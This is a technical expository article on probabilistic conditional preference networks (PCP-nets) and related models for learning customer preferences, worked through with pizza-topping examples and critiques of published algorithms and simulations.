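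The CP-nets were more accurate than lexicographic trees, with or without clusters. Gimenez and Mengin attribute this to the trees' assumption that some features always take priority over others. The difference may be small in practice. In the 2018 experiments, which used a history of the same size, accuracy rose from 78.2% for one tree with single-feature nodes to 88.0% for three trees with up to three features per node. That is close to the 88.4% for three CP-nets, although the two studies divided the data differently.

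Bayesian networks used directly were more accurate than either, and came close to the estimated upper limit on the small and medium histories. But they were up to a hundred times slower, and on the big history they didn't finish within 72 hours. Gimenez and Mengin suspect that this was partly due to their software, since faster algorithms exist. The CP-nets took at most three milliseconds per recommendation, which is fast enough for a website or a phone.

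These accuracies are hard to judge because most features in the small history have only two values, and the comparison doesn't include always recommending each feature's most common value as a baseline. If nine in ten buyers chose air conditioning, always recommending it would be right 90% of the time.

The results also show that converting a Bayesian network works almost as well as learning a CP-net directly, despite Laing's objection. But this test can't show whether the arrows represent preferences. In the example with both toppings or neither, a Bayesian network given an order without peppers will correctly predict no pepperoni. A CP-net with an arrow from pepperoni to peppers will still recommend pepperoni, because its recommendations follow the arrows in one direction only. The test counts this as an error because the buyer wanted neither topping. If the peppers had run out instead,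 pepperoni might have been the right recommendation.

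## What does a probability distribution over preference models say?

A single CP-net can record that most customers want peppers, but not that 70% of them do. A probabilistic CP-net, or PCP-net, records that percentage by attaching a probability to every preference rule. Bigot, Fargier and colleagues proposed the idea in 2013 in *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks*, and Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues proposed it the same year in *Updates and Uncertainty in CP-Nets*.

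### A probability for every rule

A PCP-net has the same graph and tables as a CP-net, but each line of a table gives the probability that the preference goes one way rather than the other. Suppose a pizzeria offers only pepperoni and mushrooms, and pepperoni is the parent of mushrooms:

| Topping | Situation | Probability that the customer prefers to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | always | 0.6 |
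| Mushrooms | pepperoni on the pizza | 0.5 |
| Mushrooms | no pepperoni | 0.95 |

To draw a CP-net from this table, go through the lines and pick a preference for each at random, with the stated probability and independently of the other lines. The probability of a whole CP-net N is therefore the product of the probabilities of its rules:

P(N) = ∏ p(N's rule for feature X, given parent values u),

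with one factor for every feature X and every combination u of its parents' values. For example, one possible customer wants pepperoni, no mushrooms with it, and mushrooms if there is no pepperoni. The probability of that CP-net is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.285. Three lines with two possible preferences each give eight CP-nets, and their probabilities add up to 1. An ordinary CP-net is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

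The saving is large. Eighty lines are enough for twenty toppings with at most two parents each, and they define a distribution over 2^80 CP-nets, or about 10^24. A feature with more than two values needs a probability for each ranking of its values, and five kinds of crust have 120 rankings. Bigot and colleagues suggest listing only the likely rankings and dividing the remaining probability among the others. They also restrict their analysis to acyclic graphs.

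In some of the eight CP-nets the arrow makes no difference, because the customer wants mushrooms on every pizza or on none. Cornelio, Goldsmith and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning with PCP-Nets*, show how to calculate the probability that an arrow matters. Here it is

1 − (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.5.

### Whose probabilities are they?

The probabilities can describe a population. If each customer has a CP-net on the same graph, the probability of a rule is the share of customers whose nets contain it. Bigot and colleagues extend this to customers who each reveal very little. For example, a car buyer who picks a colour after settling the other options reveals one rule about colour.

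A probability distribution over preference models can also describe one person whose preferences vary. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers Italian food 90% of the time and a burger with fries the other 10%. Cornelio's doctoral thesis, *Preference reasoning and aggregation over combinatorial domains in uncertain and multi-agent scenarios*, gives an intermediate case, a Netflix account shared by one person who prefers dramas and another who prefers action films. Netflix can't tell who is watching, so the household looks like a single viewer with changeable tastes.

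Finally, the person may have one fixed CP-net, with some errors in the records. In that case, most of the CP-nets in the distribution don't represent anyone's preferences. They are the CP-nets one would infer from records with different errors.

The same mathematics works for all three readings, as Cornelio and colleagues point out, but the predictions differ. A probability of 0.7 can mean that 70% of customers always want peppers or that each customer wants them 70% of the time. If the 0.7 comes entirely from recording errors, the customer wants peppers every time, and a kitchen that left them off 30% of the pizzas would be reproducing the errors. The definition of a PCP-net doesn't specify which reading applies, so whoever uses one has to decide.

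A probability of 0.7 does not measure how much a customer likes peppers, because someone with a slight but steady preference could choose them every time. Random utility models, however, do connect how strongly people prefer an option with how often they choose it.

### Uncertainty about a fixed preference

A distribution can also describe a learner's uncertainty about a person whose preferences never vary. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* (Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, 2008) studies people with lexicographic preferences, such as a diner who always prefers vegetarian dishes and uses mildness only to break ties. The learner knows which value of each feature is better, but not which features matter or in what order. The observations contain no errors, although the person may choose arbitrarily between tied options.

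Many orders of importance usually fit the observations. Earlier learning algorithms picked one. Yaman and colleagues instead sample the models that fit and take a vote among them, weighting each model's vote by its probability given the data.

In one example with five features, three observed comparisons leave 31 of the 326 possible models. For two new options, 20 of the 31 models rank the first higher, 7 rank the second higher and 4 rank them equally. If the 31 models are equally likely, the learner should be about 65% confident that the person prefers the first option. This doesn't mean the person would choose the first option 65% of the time, because they have one true order of importance for the features. A single choice of the first option would therefore let the learner discard the 7 models that rank the second higher. If a customer's preferences vary, a single answer rules out very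 little, and further answers only improve the estimate of how often each preference occurs.

Laing's score for a rule also measures the learner's confidence. The score was 0.97 for nine receipts with peppers and three without, whereas the corresponding entry in a PCP-net would be about 0.75, the proportion of receipts with peppers. If 900 receipts had peppers and 300 didn't, the score would rise almost to 1, but the PCP-net entry would still be about 0.75. A PCP-net doesn't record how much evidence its probabilities are based on, which matters when a learner has to estimate them from only a few choices.

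### The chance that a pizza is the favourite

The forward sweep finds the unconditional optimum of a CP-net by reading one line from each table. In the two-topping example, it ends at the mushroom pizza if the customer prefers no pepperoni and wants mushrooms when there is none. Two of the eight CP-nets meet these conditions, because the sweep doesn't use the line about mushrooms with pepperoni, which can hold either preference. Each has probability 0.19, so the mushroom pizza is the favourite with probability 0.38. This equals the product of the two relevant probabilities, 0.4 × 0.95.

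This works for any acyclic PCP-net. An outcome o is optimal exactly when, for every feature, the CP-net prefers the value in o given the parents' values in o. Since the rules are independent,

P(o is optimal) = ∏ p(o's value of X is preferred, given o's values of X's parents),

with one factor per feature. The lines that the sweep doesn't read drop out, because the probabilities of their possible settings add up to 1. The four pizzas have these probabilities:

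| Pizza | Calculation | Probability of being the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni and mushrooms | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Pepperoni | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Mushrooms | 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Plain | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.02 |

The formula is that of a Bayesian network, where the probability of a complete set of values is the product of each value's probability given its parents. Boutilier and colleagues warned that CP-nets resemble Bayesian networks only on the surface, because an arrow in a CP-net implies a much weaker relation. For a PCP-net the connection is exact, but only for the favourites. Cornelio and colleagues call the resulting Bayesian network the Opt-net. It has the same graph as the PCP-net, and for features with more than two values, it adds together the probabilities of all rankings with the same top value. This loses information about second choices. In one of their examples, two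 rankings, each with probability 0.4, share the same best value but order the other two differently, and the Opt-net contains only the best value's total probability of 0.8.

When a topping is out of stock, the correct calculation sets that topping to absent and leaves the probabilities of its parents unchanged. If the mushrooms run out, the probability that a customer prefers pepperoni is still 60%, because the restaurant has to serve all its customers. An easy mistake is to use 0.30/0.32, or 94%, which is the share who want pepperoni among only those customers whose favourite has no mushrooms anyway. Cornelio and colleagues do the correct calculation by deleting the fixed feature from the PCP-net and keeping only the rows of its children's tables that match the fixed value.

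### The likeliest favourite

If the restaurant could make only one pizza and wanted to match as many customers' favourites as possible, it should make the mushroom pizza, because that is the favourite of nearly all of the 40% who don't want pepperoni. A forward sweep that took the likelier value at each step would miss it. The sweep would choose pepperoni first, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Mushrooms would then be a toss-up, because the customers who want pepperoni are evenly split on them. Either way, the resulting pizza would be the favourite of only 30%.

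The sweep finds the optimum of the most probable CP-net, which has the more likely preference on every line. Cornelio and colleagues distinguish this from the most probable optimum, the most common favourite, which here is the mushroom pizza. The most probable optimum isn't always the better choice for a group. In this example, it would lose a vote against pepperoni and mushrooms, which 60% of customers prefer to mushrooms alone. In Cornelio and colleagues' simulations with groups of twenty CP-nets, the most probable optimum also did worse in head-to-head comparisons than the optimum of the most probable CP-net. They proved that a group would reach the latter by voting on one feature at a time, with parents first.

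To find the likeliest favourite when no feature has more than one parent, a program can work backwards from the features that nothing depends on. Bigot and colleagues showed that this takes time proportional to the number of features. In the example:

1. With pepperoni, the best achievable probability for mushrooms is 0.5. Without pepperoni, it is 0.95.
2. Choosing pepperoni therefore gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and leaving it off gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.
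3. The program leaves off the pepperoni and then adds the mushrooms.

Published accounts disagree about how hard the problem is for other graphs. Cornelio's thesis states that it takes polynomial time, without restricting the graph. The introduction to *Reasoning with PCP-nets in a Multi-Agent Context* (Cornelio, Grandi and colleagues, 2015) requires only a limit on the number of parents, but a later section requires bounded induced width. Induced width is roughly the number of features a program must track at once. The 2021 paper notes that finding the most probable set of values in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and concludes that finding the most likely favourite is no harder. It gives a polynomial-time result for polytrees with bounded induced width. A polytree is a graph with no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored.

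The 2021 paper is right to restrict the graph. Any Bayesian network with two-valued features is the Opt-net of some PCP-net with the same arrows and the same probabilities, so the two problems are equally hard.

Finding the likeliest optimum is NP-hard even when no feature has more than three parents. To see this, consider a logic puzzle with n true-or-false unknowns and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The model has a feature for each unknown, with probability 0.5 for each value, and a feature for each condition, with its three unknowns as parents. If the parents' values satisfy the condition, its feature takes its first value with probability 1. Otherwise, each value has probability 0.5. The likeliest optimum then has probability 1/2^n if the puzzle has a solution, and at most half that if it doesn't. Finding it would therefore show whether the puzzle has a solution,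 which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Bounded induced width is enough, provided the program has a suitable order for processing the features. The graph doesn't also have to be a polytree, because the standard Bayesian network algorithms that the 2021 paper relies on don't require it.

### One pizza against another

The probability that one outcome dominates another is the total probability of the CP-nets in which it does. For a swap pair, this is just the probability of one rule. Pizzas that differ in two toppings take more work. For pepperoni alone to dominate mushrooms alone, the customer must want pepperoni and must prefer no mushrooms in at least one of the two situations. One situation is enough because the chain of improvements can take the mushrooms off either before or after adding the pepperoni. The probability is

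0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.315.

The probability that mushrooms alone dominates pepperoni alone is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.39. This and the 0.315 probability that pepperoni dominates mushrooms don't add up to 1, because the two pizzas are incomparable in the remaining 29.5% of cases. A shop that took 0.315 to mean that the other 68.5% prefer mushrooms would be badly wrong, since only 39% do.

When each feature has at most one parent, Bigot and colleagues can calculate the probability of dominance in time O(2^(2k²) · n), for n features of which k differ between the two outcomes. The time grows linearly with n, but the factor multiplying n rises from 4 for one difference to 256 for two and 262,144 for three. They argue that this is acceptable because a recommender usually compares similar products, after the customer has chosen many of the features.

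For acyclic graphs, they prove that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. It remains #P-hard even if no feature has more than four parents and no path has more than three arrows. They also state that it remains so if each feature has at most one child, and the 2021 paper repeats this, but it seems to be a mistake. Under all three limits, no connected group could have more than 85 features. A program could solve each group separately and multiply the results, so the total time would grow only in proportion to the number of groups. In their proof's construction, a feature can have up to four children, and the hardness result holds without the one-child limit.

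Cornelio and colleagues give a quick way to approximate the probability of dominance for polytrees with two-valued features, by calculating a lower and an upper bound. The upper bound uses only the differing features whose ancestors in the graph are the same in both outcomes. The lower bound requires, for every differing feature, at least one favourable rule among those that could apply on the way from one outcome to the other. For pepperoni alone against mushrooms alone, the bounds are 0.315 and 0.6, and the true probability is 0.315.

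In simulations with up to 30 features, the average gap between the bounds was mostly 0.1 to 0.2. With up to seven features, where Cornelio and colleagues could compute the exact answer, the lower bound was within 0.006 of it on average. This is encouraging, but the true probability tends to fall towards zero as features are added, which makes a small absolute error easier to achieve. The accuracy of the lower bound in larger nets is unknown.

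### When tastes go together

All these calculations assume that the rules are independent. If the same 30% of customers break the rules about both peppers and mushrooms, 70% follow both rules, but a PCP-net gives 49%.

The error can be much larger. Suppose half the customers want both pepperoni and mushrooms on any pizza, and the other half want neither. Every rule then has probability 0.5, and the PCP-net makes each of the four possible pizzas the favourite of 25% of customers, even though nobody wants just one topping. If ten toppings all went together in this way, the PCP-net would give each of the two real favourites a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2.

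Cornelio and colleagues use a pair of CP-nets like this to prove that some distributions don't correspond to any PCP-net. If q₁ is the probability of wanting pepperoni and q₂ the probability of wanting mushrooms, the PCP-net would need q₁q₂ = 0.5 and (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) = 0.5. No probabilities satisfy both equations. To rule out customers who want only one topping, q₁ and q₂ would both have to be 1 or both be 0, and then all the customers would want the same toppings.

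Adding an arrow from pepperoni to mushrooms can make the PCP-net match the customers' favourite pizzas while misrepresenting their other preferences. If the probability of wanting mushrooms is 1 with pepperoni and 0 without it, the PCP-net gets the favourites exactly right, but it also implies that everyone wants mushrooms on a pepperoni pizza. Half the customers would still prefer a pepperoni pizza without mushrooms. The people who like pepperoni also like mushrooms, but whether someone likes mushrooms doesn't depend on what else is on the pizza.

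Treating the lines of a single table as independent causes a different error. Suppose 90% of customers want mushrooms on every pizza and 10% want them on none, so nobody's preference depends on the pepperoni. If the PCP-net includes the arrow from pepperoni to mushrooms anyway, both lines of the mushroom table have probability 0.9. The calculated probability that a customer's preference depends on the pepperoni is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, although the true share is zero.

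Bigot and colleagues prove that a PCP-net gives the exact share of people who prefer each side of a swap pair if each rule's probability is the share of individual CP-nets that contain it. An acyclic CP-net orders a swap pair by a single rule, so the probability that one side is better is the share of people who have that rule, whatever other tastes they share. In the divided group, half prefer pepperoni with mushrooms to mushrooms alone, and the PCP-net gives 0.5. Half also prefer the pizza with both toppings to the plain one, but the PCP-net without an arrow gives 0.25, because that comparison needs two rules.

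The PCP-net therefore also preserves local majority winners, which are outcomes that at least half the group prefers to every outcome one change away. So a restaurant could use the summary alone to check whether a majority would prefer its standard pizza with one topping added or removed, but not to reliably compare two quite different pizzas.

Another way to summarise a group is to choose the probabilities so that the PCP-net matches the frequencies of whole CP-nets as closely as possible. Cornelio and colleagues tried this with least squares, and it did worse in their simulations than taking each rule's share. The exact result for swap pairs also no longer holds. In one of their examples, 10% of the group has a certain preference, but the fitted PCP-net gives it a probability of 5%.

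Using each rule's share, they found that the PCP-net's probability of dominance differed from the true share in the group by at most 0.047 for up to six features. But they filled in each simulated person's tables at random, so tastes were correlated only by chance. The test is therefore weak evidence about real groups, in which, as they note, people who prefer fish to meat often also prefer wine to beer.

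Both research groups defend independence as reasonable when each customer reveals only a few preferences, because the rules then come from different people. This is a good reason for a learner not to guess at connections it has no data on, but it isn't evidence that customers' tastes are unconnected, since such records would look the same either way.

Both also propose the same extension, a second Bayesian network whose features are the preference rules themselves. It could represent, for example, that three-quarters of the people who hold one rule also hold another. Bigot and colleagues expect that for trees, a program could still calculate dominance with a limited number of queries to this second network. But the program would need several rules from the same person to learn the network.

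## How is the distribution learned from unrestricted choices?

If every customer orders their favourite pizza, a restaurant can estimate the rule probabilities of a PCP-net by counting orders. Bigot and colleagues (2014) based a learning method on this idea, and it needs only a list of what people chose.

The method treats each recorded item as the unconditional optimum of some user, or of one user at some moment, so the list can mix orders from thousands of people or cover one person's orders over several years. Contradictory orders make an exact learner fail, but this method can handle them because they can come from different CP-nets in the same distribution.

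The assumption that every order is a first choice is strong, because it requires everything to be in stock and each buyer to find and order exactly what they like best. Fargier and colleagues assume only that people buy better outcomes at least as often as worse ones, which allows for second choices.

### Estimating a rule by counting

Suppose that the graph is known and every feature has two values. Take a feature X and some values u of its parents. The forward sweep through a customer's CP-net sets the parents first, then reads the line for u in X's table. The rules in a PCP-net are independent, so customers whose favourites contain u are no more or less likely than others to prefer x on that line. Therefore

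P(favourite contains u and x) = P(favourite contains u) · p(u : x ≻ x′).

Dividing both sides by P(favourite contains u) and replacing the probabilities with counts gives the estimate

p(u : x ≻ x′) ≈ (orders with u and x) / (orders with u).

Bigot and colleagues illustrate their paper with a PCP-net over four features, A to D. If A is pepperoni and B is mushrooms, 30% of customers want pepperoni. On a pizza with pepperoni, 10% want mushrooms, and on a pizza without it, everyone does. A hundred orders that match these probabilities exactly would look like this:

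| | With mushrooms | Without mushrooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pepperoni | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Without pepperoni | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The estimates are 30/100 = 0.3 for pepperoni, 3/30 = 0.1 for mushrooms with pepperoni, and 70/70 = 1 for mushrooms without it. In real samples, the number of pizzas with mushrooms among 30 pepperoni pizzas would be between zero and six about 97% of the time, so the estimate of 0.1 could easily have been 0 or 0.2.

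Only 30 customers provide any evidence about mushrooms on a pepperoni pizza. The method assumes that the other 70, who left the pepperoni off, would want mushrooms on that pizza at the same rate. If all 70 like mushrooms on everything, the orders would be the same, but the true share who want mushrooms with pepperoni would be 73%, not 10%.

### Updating after each order

A restaurant can also update the estimates as orders arrive. For each topping, the program finds the line that matches the order's parent values and changes its probability p to

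p + η(x − p),

where x is 1 if the order has the topping and 0 if it doesn't, and η is the step size. An order for pepperoni and mushrooms changes the line about mushrooms with pepperoni, but not the line about mushrooms without it.

Bigot and colleagues set η to 1/k, where k is the number of times the program has updated that line, including the current update. The new estimate is then

p_k = p_(k−1) + (x_k − p_(k−1))/k = ((k − 1)p_(k−1) + x_k)/k.

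If p_(k−1) is the average of the first k − 1 observations, the numerator is the sum of all k, so p_k is their average. The update therefore gives the same answer as counting. For example, if the order after the first hundred is for pepperoni and mushrooms, the estimate for mushrooms with pepperoni rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9/31 = 4/31 ≈ 0.129.

The program needs to store only p and k for each line, and each order changes only one line per topping. This makes it fast enough for a recommender, which Bigot and colleagues think should respond within a quarter of a second.

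The first update has a step size of 1, so it replaces the starting value, and the estimate after one order is either 0 or 1. If the true probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected squared error after k orders is 1/(6k), while always guessing 0.5 has an expected squared error of 1/12. The estimate is therefore worse than the guess after one order, equally good after two, and better from the third on. A standard remedy is to start each line with two imaginary orders, one with the topping and one without.

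### Should old orders count as much as new ones?

Bigot and colleagues also want to use the update to adapt a group's PCP-net to a new user, time or place. A step size of 1/k is poorly suited to this, because if a line already summarises a thousand orders from other people, the new user's first order changes it by at most a thousandth.

Bauer, Koller and Singer (1997), in *Update rules for parameter estimation in Bayesian networks*, also discuss whether the step should shrink or stay fixed. A shrinking step is intuitive because a new observation should have less effect on a model already based on many observations. But fixed steps had worked very well in other learning tasks, and the paper leaves open which is better for Bayesian networks.

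A fixed step gives recent orders more weight. Suppose a customer has had peppers in 90 of 100 orders, then stops liking them and leaves them out of the next 14. With a step of 1/k, the estimate falls only from 0.9 to 90/114 ≈ 0.79. With a fixed step of 0.05, it falls to about 0.44.

A fixed step, however, never averages out the noise. Bigot and colleagues give the two usual conditions for convergence. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move away from any starting point, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random variation dies out. Steps of 1/k meet both conditions, but a fixed step fails the second. With a step of 0.05, the estimate never becomes more precise than an average of about 39 orders, however long the restaurant collects data. That may be acceptable if a customer's tastes change, but it wastes data if they don't.

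### Combinations that nobody orders

The method can't estimate a rule if no favourite contains the necessary parent values. In the example, pepperoni and mushrooms are both parents of a third feature, which we can call peppers. Its table needs a line for each of four combinations:

| Pizza | Orders that bear on the rule about peppers |
|---|---|
| Pepperoni and mushrooms | 3 |
| Pepperoni, no mushrooms | 27 |
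| Mushrooms, no pepperoni | 70 |
| Neither | 0 |

For pizzas with neither topping, the estimate is 0/0. More orders won't help, because under this PCP-net everyone who doesn't want pepperoni wants mushrooms. The estimate would matter only if mushrooms were unavailable.

Rare combinations are nearly as difficult. The true probability that a customer who chooses both pepperoni and mushrooms also wants peppers is 0.5, but an estimate from three such orders can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To reduce the standard error to 0.05, the restaurant would need about 100 such orders, which means more than 3,000 orders in total, since only 3% of customers choose both toppings.

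These gaps have little effect on predictions of what people will order from a full menu, because few or no favourites depend on the missing lines. They matter more when something is out of stock. One remedy is to use orders from days when some options were unavailable. Another is to question the current user. *Apprentissage de CP-nets probabilistes* (Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini, 2014), a short paper on the same method, suggests doing this to add constraints when a preference has a probability close to 0. For example, the restaurant could ask a customer who has just ordered mushrooms what they would have on a pizza without them.

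### Two PCP-nets with the same favourites

So far, we have assumed that the graph is known. If it isn't, Bigot and colleagues suggest learning it with existing methods for Bayesian networks, since the favourites of a PCP-net follow a Bayesian network with the same graph. But different PCP-nets can produce exactly the same favourites.

They show this by reversing the arrow between A and B, so that the preference about pepperoni depends on the mushrooms. The new probabilities can be read from the table of a hundred orders:

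- 73 of the 100 pizzas have mushrooms, so the probability of wanting mushrooms is 0.73.
- 3 of the 73 pizzas with mushrooms have pepperoni, so the probability of wanting pepperoni with mushrooms is about 0.041.
- All 27 pizzas without mushrooms have pepperoni, so the probability of wanting pepperoni without mushrooms is 1.

Multiplying these gives back the original shares. For example, the share of customers whose favourite has both toppings is 0.73 × 3/73 = 0.03. Unrestricted orders could not show which PCP-net is right, however many there were.

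The difference matters when the restaurant runs out of mushrooms. The original PCP-net predicts that 30 customers in 100 will want pepperoni, while the reversed one predicts that all 100 will. A restaurant that relied on the wrong one could buy more than three times the pepperoni it needed, or less than a third of it.

### Which arrows can orders settle?

Sometimes the orders do show the direction. Verma and Pearl proved in 1991 that two Bayesian network graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of features, ignoring direction, and have the same v-structures (*Quotient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Learning Bayesian Network Structures*, 2024). A v-structure is a feature with two parents that are not linked to each other.

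Suppose customers choose pepperoni and olives independently, and add mushrooms whenever a pizza has neither, and only then. Pepperoni and olives are unrelated across all orders, but among pizzas without mushrooms, every one that lacks pepperoni has olives. Without an extra link between pepperoni and olives, only arrows from both of them to mushrooms can produce this pattern, so we can infer the direction of both arrows from the orders.

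The example of Bigot and colleagues contains no v-structure. Pepperoni is a parent of mushrooms, both are parents of peppers, and peppers are the only parent of the fourth feature, say olives. Peppers are the only feature with two parents, and those parents are linked.

To find the equivalent graphs, a program can reverse one arrow at a time. In *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (1995), Chickering proved that this reaches every equivalent graph if each reversed arrow is "covered", meaning that the feature it points to has the same parents as the feature it starts from, apart from that feature itself. In this example, there are eight equivalent graphs:

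- If the arrow from peppers to olives keeps its direction, the other three toppings can come in any of six orders.
- If olives become a parent of peppers, peppers must be a parent of both pepperoni and mushrooms, because otherwise there would be a new v-structure. The arrow between pepperoni and mushrooms can still go either way, which gives two more graphs.

The direction of each of the four links varies among these graphs, so the orders can show which toppings are linked but not which way any link points.

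### Using a known order of features

Bigot and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to know in advance an order of the features that puts parents before the features that depend on them. If pepperoni comes before mushrooms, the arrow can only go from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the counts then give the probabilities.

They suggest that a website where customers configure a product could use the order of its questions. If it always asks about pepperoni before mushrooms, a model of customers' preferences can follow the same order, at least as an approximation.

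This works for predicting the next answer on the website. If the site asked about mushrooms first, it would learn the probabilities 0.73, 0.041 and 1, which are the correct shares of customers who choose each topping given their previous answers. But the arrow's direction would come from the website's design, so the restaurant couldn't use it to predict what customers would do if the mushrooms ran out.

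### Asking about the direction

The other remedy is to ask users directly. If the learned Bayesian network links X and Y, the program asks some users which value of Y they prefer for each of X's two values. If the two sets of answers approach the same proportions, Bigot and colleagues conclude that the preference about Y doesn't depend on X. Otherwise Y depends on X, and since the graph has no cycles, X can't depend on Y.

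These questions don't require consistent answers, unlike the ones Koriche and Zanuttini use to find a parent. A stray answer slightly changes a proportion but doesn't create a false dependence by itself.

The number of answers needed to each question depends on how much the proportions differ. In the example, 10% of customers want mushrooms on a pizza with pepperoni and 100% want them on a pizza without it, so a few answers to each question would usually be enough. If the proportions were 50% and 60%, a standard test at the 5% level would need nearly 400 answers to each question for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bigot and colleagues don't give a rule for when to stop asking.

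It is also risky to ask about only one of the two toppings. The hundred orders have a third possible explanation, in which neither preference depends on the other. Three customers always want both toppings, 27 always want only pepperoni, and 70 always want only mushrooms. The three explanations predict different answers:

| Share of customers who want | Mushrooms depend on pepperoni | Pepperoni depends on mushrooms | Neither depends on the other |
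|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, on a pizza with pepperoni | 10% | 73% | 73% |
| Mushrooms, on a pizza without pepperoni | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| Pepperoni, on a pizza with mushrooms | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| Pepperoni, on a pizza without mushrooms | 30% | 100% | 30% |

If customers have the fixed tastes in the last column, the restaurant will get the answer 73% to both questions about mushrooms. It will correctly conclude that mushrooms don't depend on pepperoni. But the procedure assumes that a link must represent a dependence in one direction or the other, so the restaurant will also conclude that pepperoni depends on mushrooms, which is false. Asking all four questions would reveal the mistake.

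Even then, no PCP-net could represent these customers, because its rules are independent.

### What the simulations measured

Bigot and colleagues tested the update rule on random PCP-nets with 5, 10 and 15 features, running 500 trials for each size. They gave the learner the correct graph and an initial probability of 0.5 for every rule. After every ten observations, they measured how far the learned PCP-net was from the true one.

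It used the sum of the squared differences between the true and learned rule probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of favourites, which is 0 when they are identical. It estimated the divergence from a sample of outcomes.

The divergence can be calculated in either direction. In the direction they used, a pizza that is some customers' favourite adds nothing to the sum if the learned PCP-net wrongly gives it a probability of 0. In the other direction, that error would make the divergence infinite. Such zeros are common early on with a step size of 1/k, because a line's estimate is always 0 or 1 after its first order.

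The observations came from two protocols, one of which simulates ordinary sales. For each observation, the program draws a customer's CP-net from the true PCP-net, finds the customer's favourite and uses it to update the learned PCP-net.

The other simulates a learner that checks its own predictions. It draws two CP-nets from the learned PCP-net and finds their optimal items. If one item is more likely to be optimal under the learned PCP-net but the other is more likely under the true one, the learner updates its probabilities using the item it underrated. The program calculates the true probabilities exactly, so each check stands for a long period of watching real users.

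The published description of this self-checking protocol seems incomplete. The learner starts by considering every item equally likely, so it can't rank any pair wrongly. Even if it treated ties as errors, its first update, with a step size of 1, would make the chosen item the favourite with certainty. That item would then always be the optimum of both CP-nets, and learning would stop. The program that Bigot and colleagues ran must have worked differently, so the simulated sales are easier to interpret.

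They report a good approximation of the true PCP-net after around 70 observations. Their French paper, which describes only the simulated sales, gives a range of 70 to 150 customers, whatever the number of features.

The number of features matters so little because each order updates one line in every table. The number of lines in each table matters more. After 70 orders, the estimate for a feature without parents has a standard error of at most 0.06. For a feature with two parents whose four combinations are equally common, each line gets about 17 orders, and the standard error can be as high as 0.12. Seventeen orders are usually enough to tell whether most customers want peppers, but if a restaurant estimates 60%, the true share could easily be 45% or 75%.

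Neither paper defines a "good approximation" numerically or reports how many parents the simulated features had, so it is hard to know whether 70 orders would be enough for a particular restaurant.

### From simulated customers to real ones

The simulated customers met every assumption of the method. They chose from a full menu, always picked their favourite and had preferences that followed independent rules on a graph the learner already knew. Bigot and colleagues did not test the method on human choices or test their proposals for learning the graph.

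Later work on real sales supports part of the approach. Gimenez and Mengin learned Bayesian networks from Renault's sales histories without knowing the graph. These networks describe what buyers chose in the same way as the favourites of a PCP-net. Their accuracy on two of the three histories suggests that learning the distribution of purchases is feasible with real data. But neither Gimenez and Mengin nor Khoshkangini and colleagues went on to learn a PCP-net.

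Choices that weren't optimal could be a more serious problem than the simulations suggest. Suppose customers have the preferences in the example, but each topping has an independent 5% chance of being added or left off by mistake. Then about 32% of the recorded pizzas have pepperoni, and 7.3% have both pepperoni and mushrooms. The estimated probability that a customer who wants pepperoni also wants mushrooms is 0.073/0.32 ≈ 0.23, more than twice the true value of 0.10.

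Nearly half of the recorded pizzas with both toppings come from customers who wanted only mushrooms and got pepperoni by mistake. So many customers want only mushrooms that even a small error rate has a large effect on the count of pepperoni pizzas, which are less common. With more orders, the estimate would converge to 23% rather than to the correct value.

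## What changes when some options were unavailable?

Running out of a pizza can distort the estimates even if all customers order their favorite of the pizzas available. Suppose 80% of customers want pepperoni, but there is none for 40 of the next 100 orders. About 48 of the other 60 customers will order it, so pepperoni appears in about 48% of all orders. Among customers who could order it, the share is 48/60 = 80%. If pepperoni keeps running out equally often, collecting more orders will make the restaurant more confident in the 48% figure without correcting it.

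The restaurant gets 48% when it treats every order as an unconditional optimum, the best of all pizzas. To get 80%, it has to treat each order as a conditional optimum, the best of the pizzas available, and not count the order as evidence about any topping that was out of stock.

### Siler's criticism

Siler objects that the method of Bigot and colleagues assumes each choice is the best of all possible options, and so wastes the information in choices made when some options were unavailable. Siler's own algorithm uses that information, but it fails when the choices conflict.

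The criticism is fair for most of the 2014 paper. The update rule has no exception for toppings that had run out, and the simulations had no shortages. But in one paragraph, Bigot and colleagues do suggest counting items sold while some options were unavailable, for cases where no favourite contains the parent values that a rule needs.

In pizza terms, suppose that everyone wants pepperoni and mushrooms, and that nobody wants peppers as well. Whether customers want olives depends on the peppers, but no unrestricted order has peppers, so these orders can't show who would want olives with them. Two kinds of restriction could:

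- If every pizza has to have peppers, every order shows whether the customer wants olives with them.
- If the pepperoni runs out, some customers may add peppers, and their orders show the same thing.

Bigot and colleagues saw that restricted choices were useful three years before Siler's thesis, but only for learning rules that ordinary sales can't reveal. They didn't combine restricted and unrestricted orders to estimate the same rule, or test either kind of estimate on restricted data.

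### The probability of a restricted order

The definition of a PCP-net leads directly to a way of combining them. Take a restriction z that fixes some features, and an outcome o that satisfies it. The forward sweep of Boutilier and colleagues ends at o exactly when, for every free feature, the customer's CP-net prefers the value in o, given the parents' values in o. The rules are independent, so

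P(o is optimal under z) = ∏ p(o's value of X is preferred, given o's values of X's parents),

with one factor for each feature X that z leaves free. This is the earlier formula for the unconditional optimum without the factors for the fixed features.

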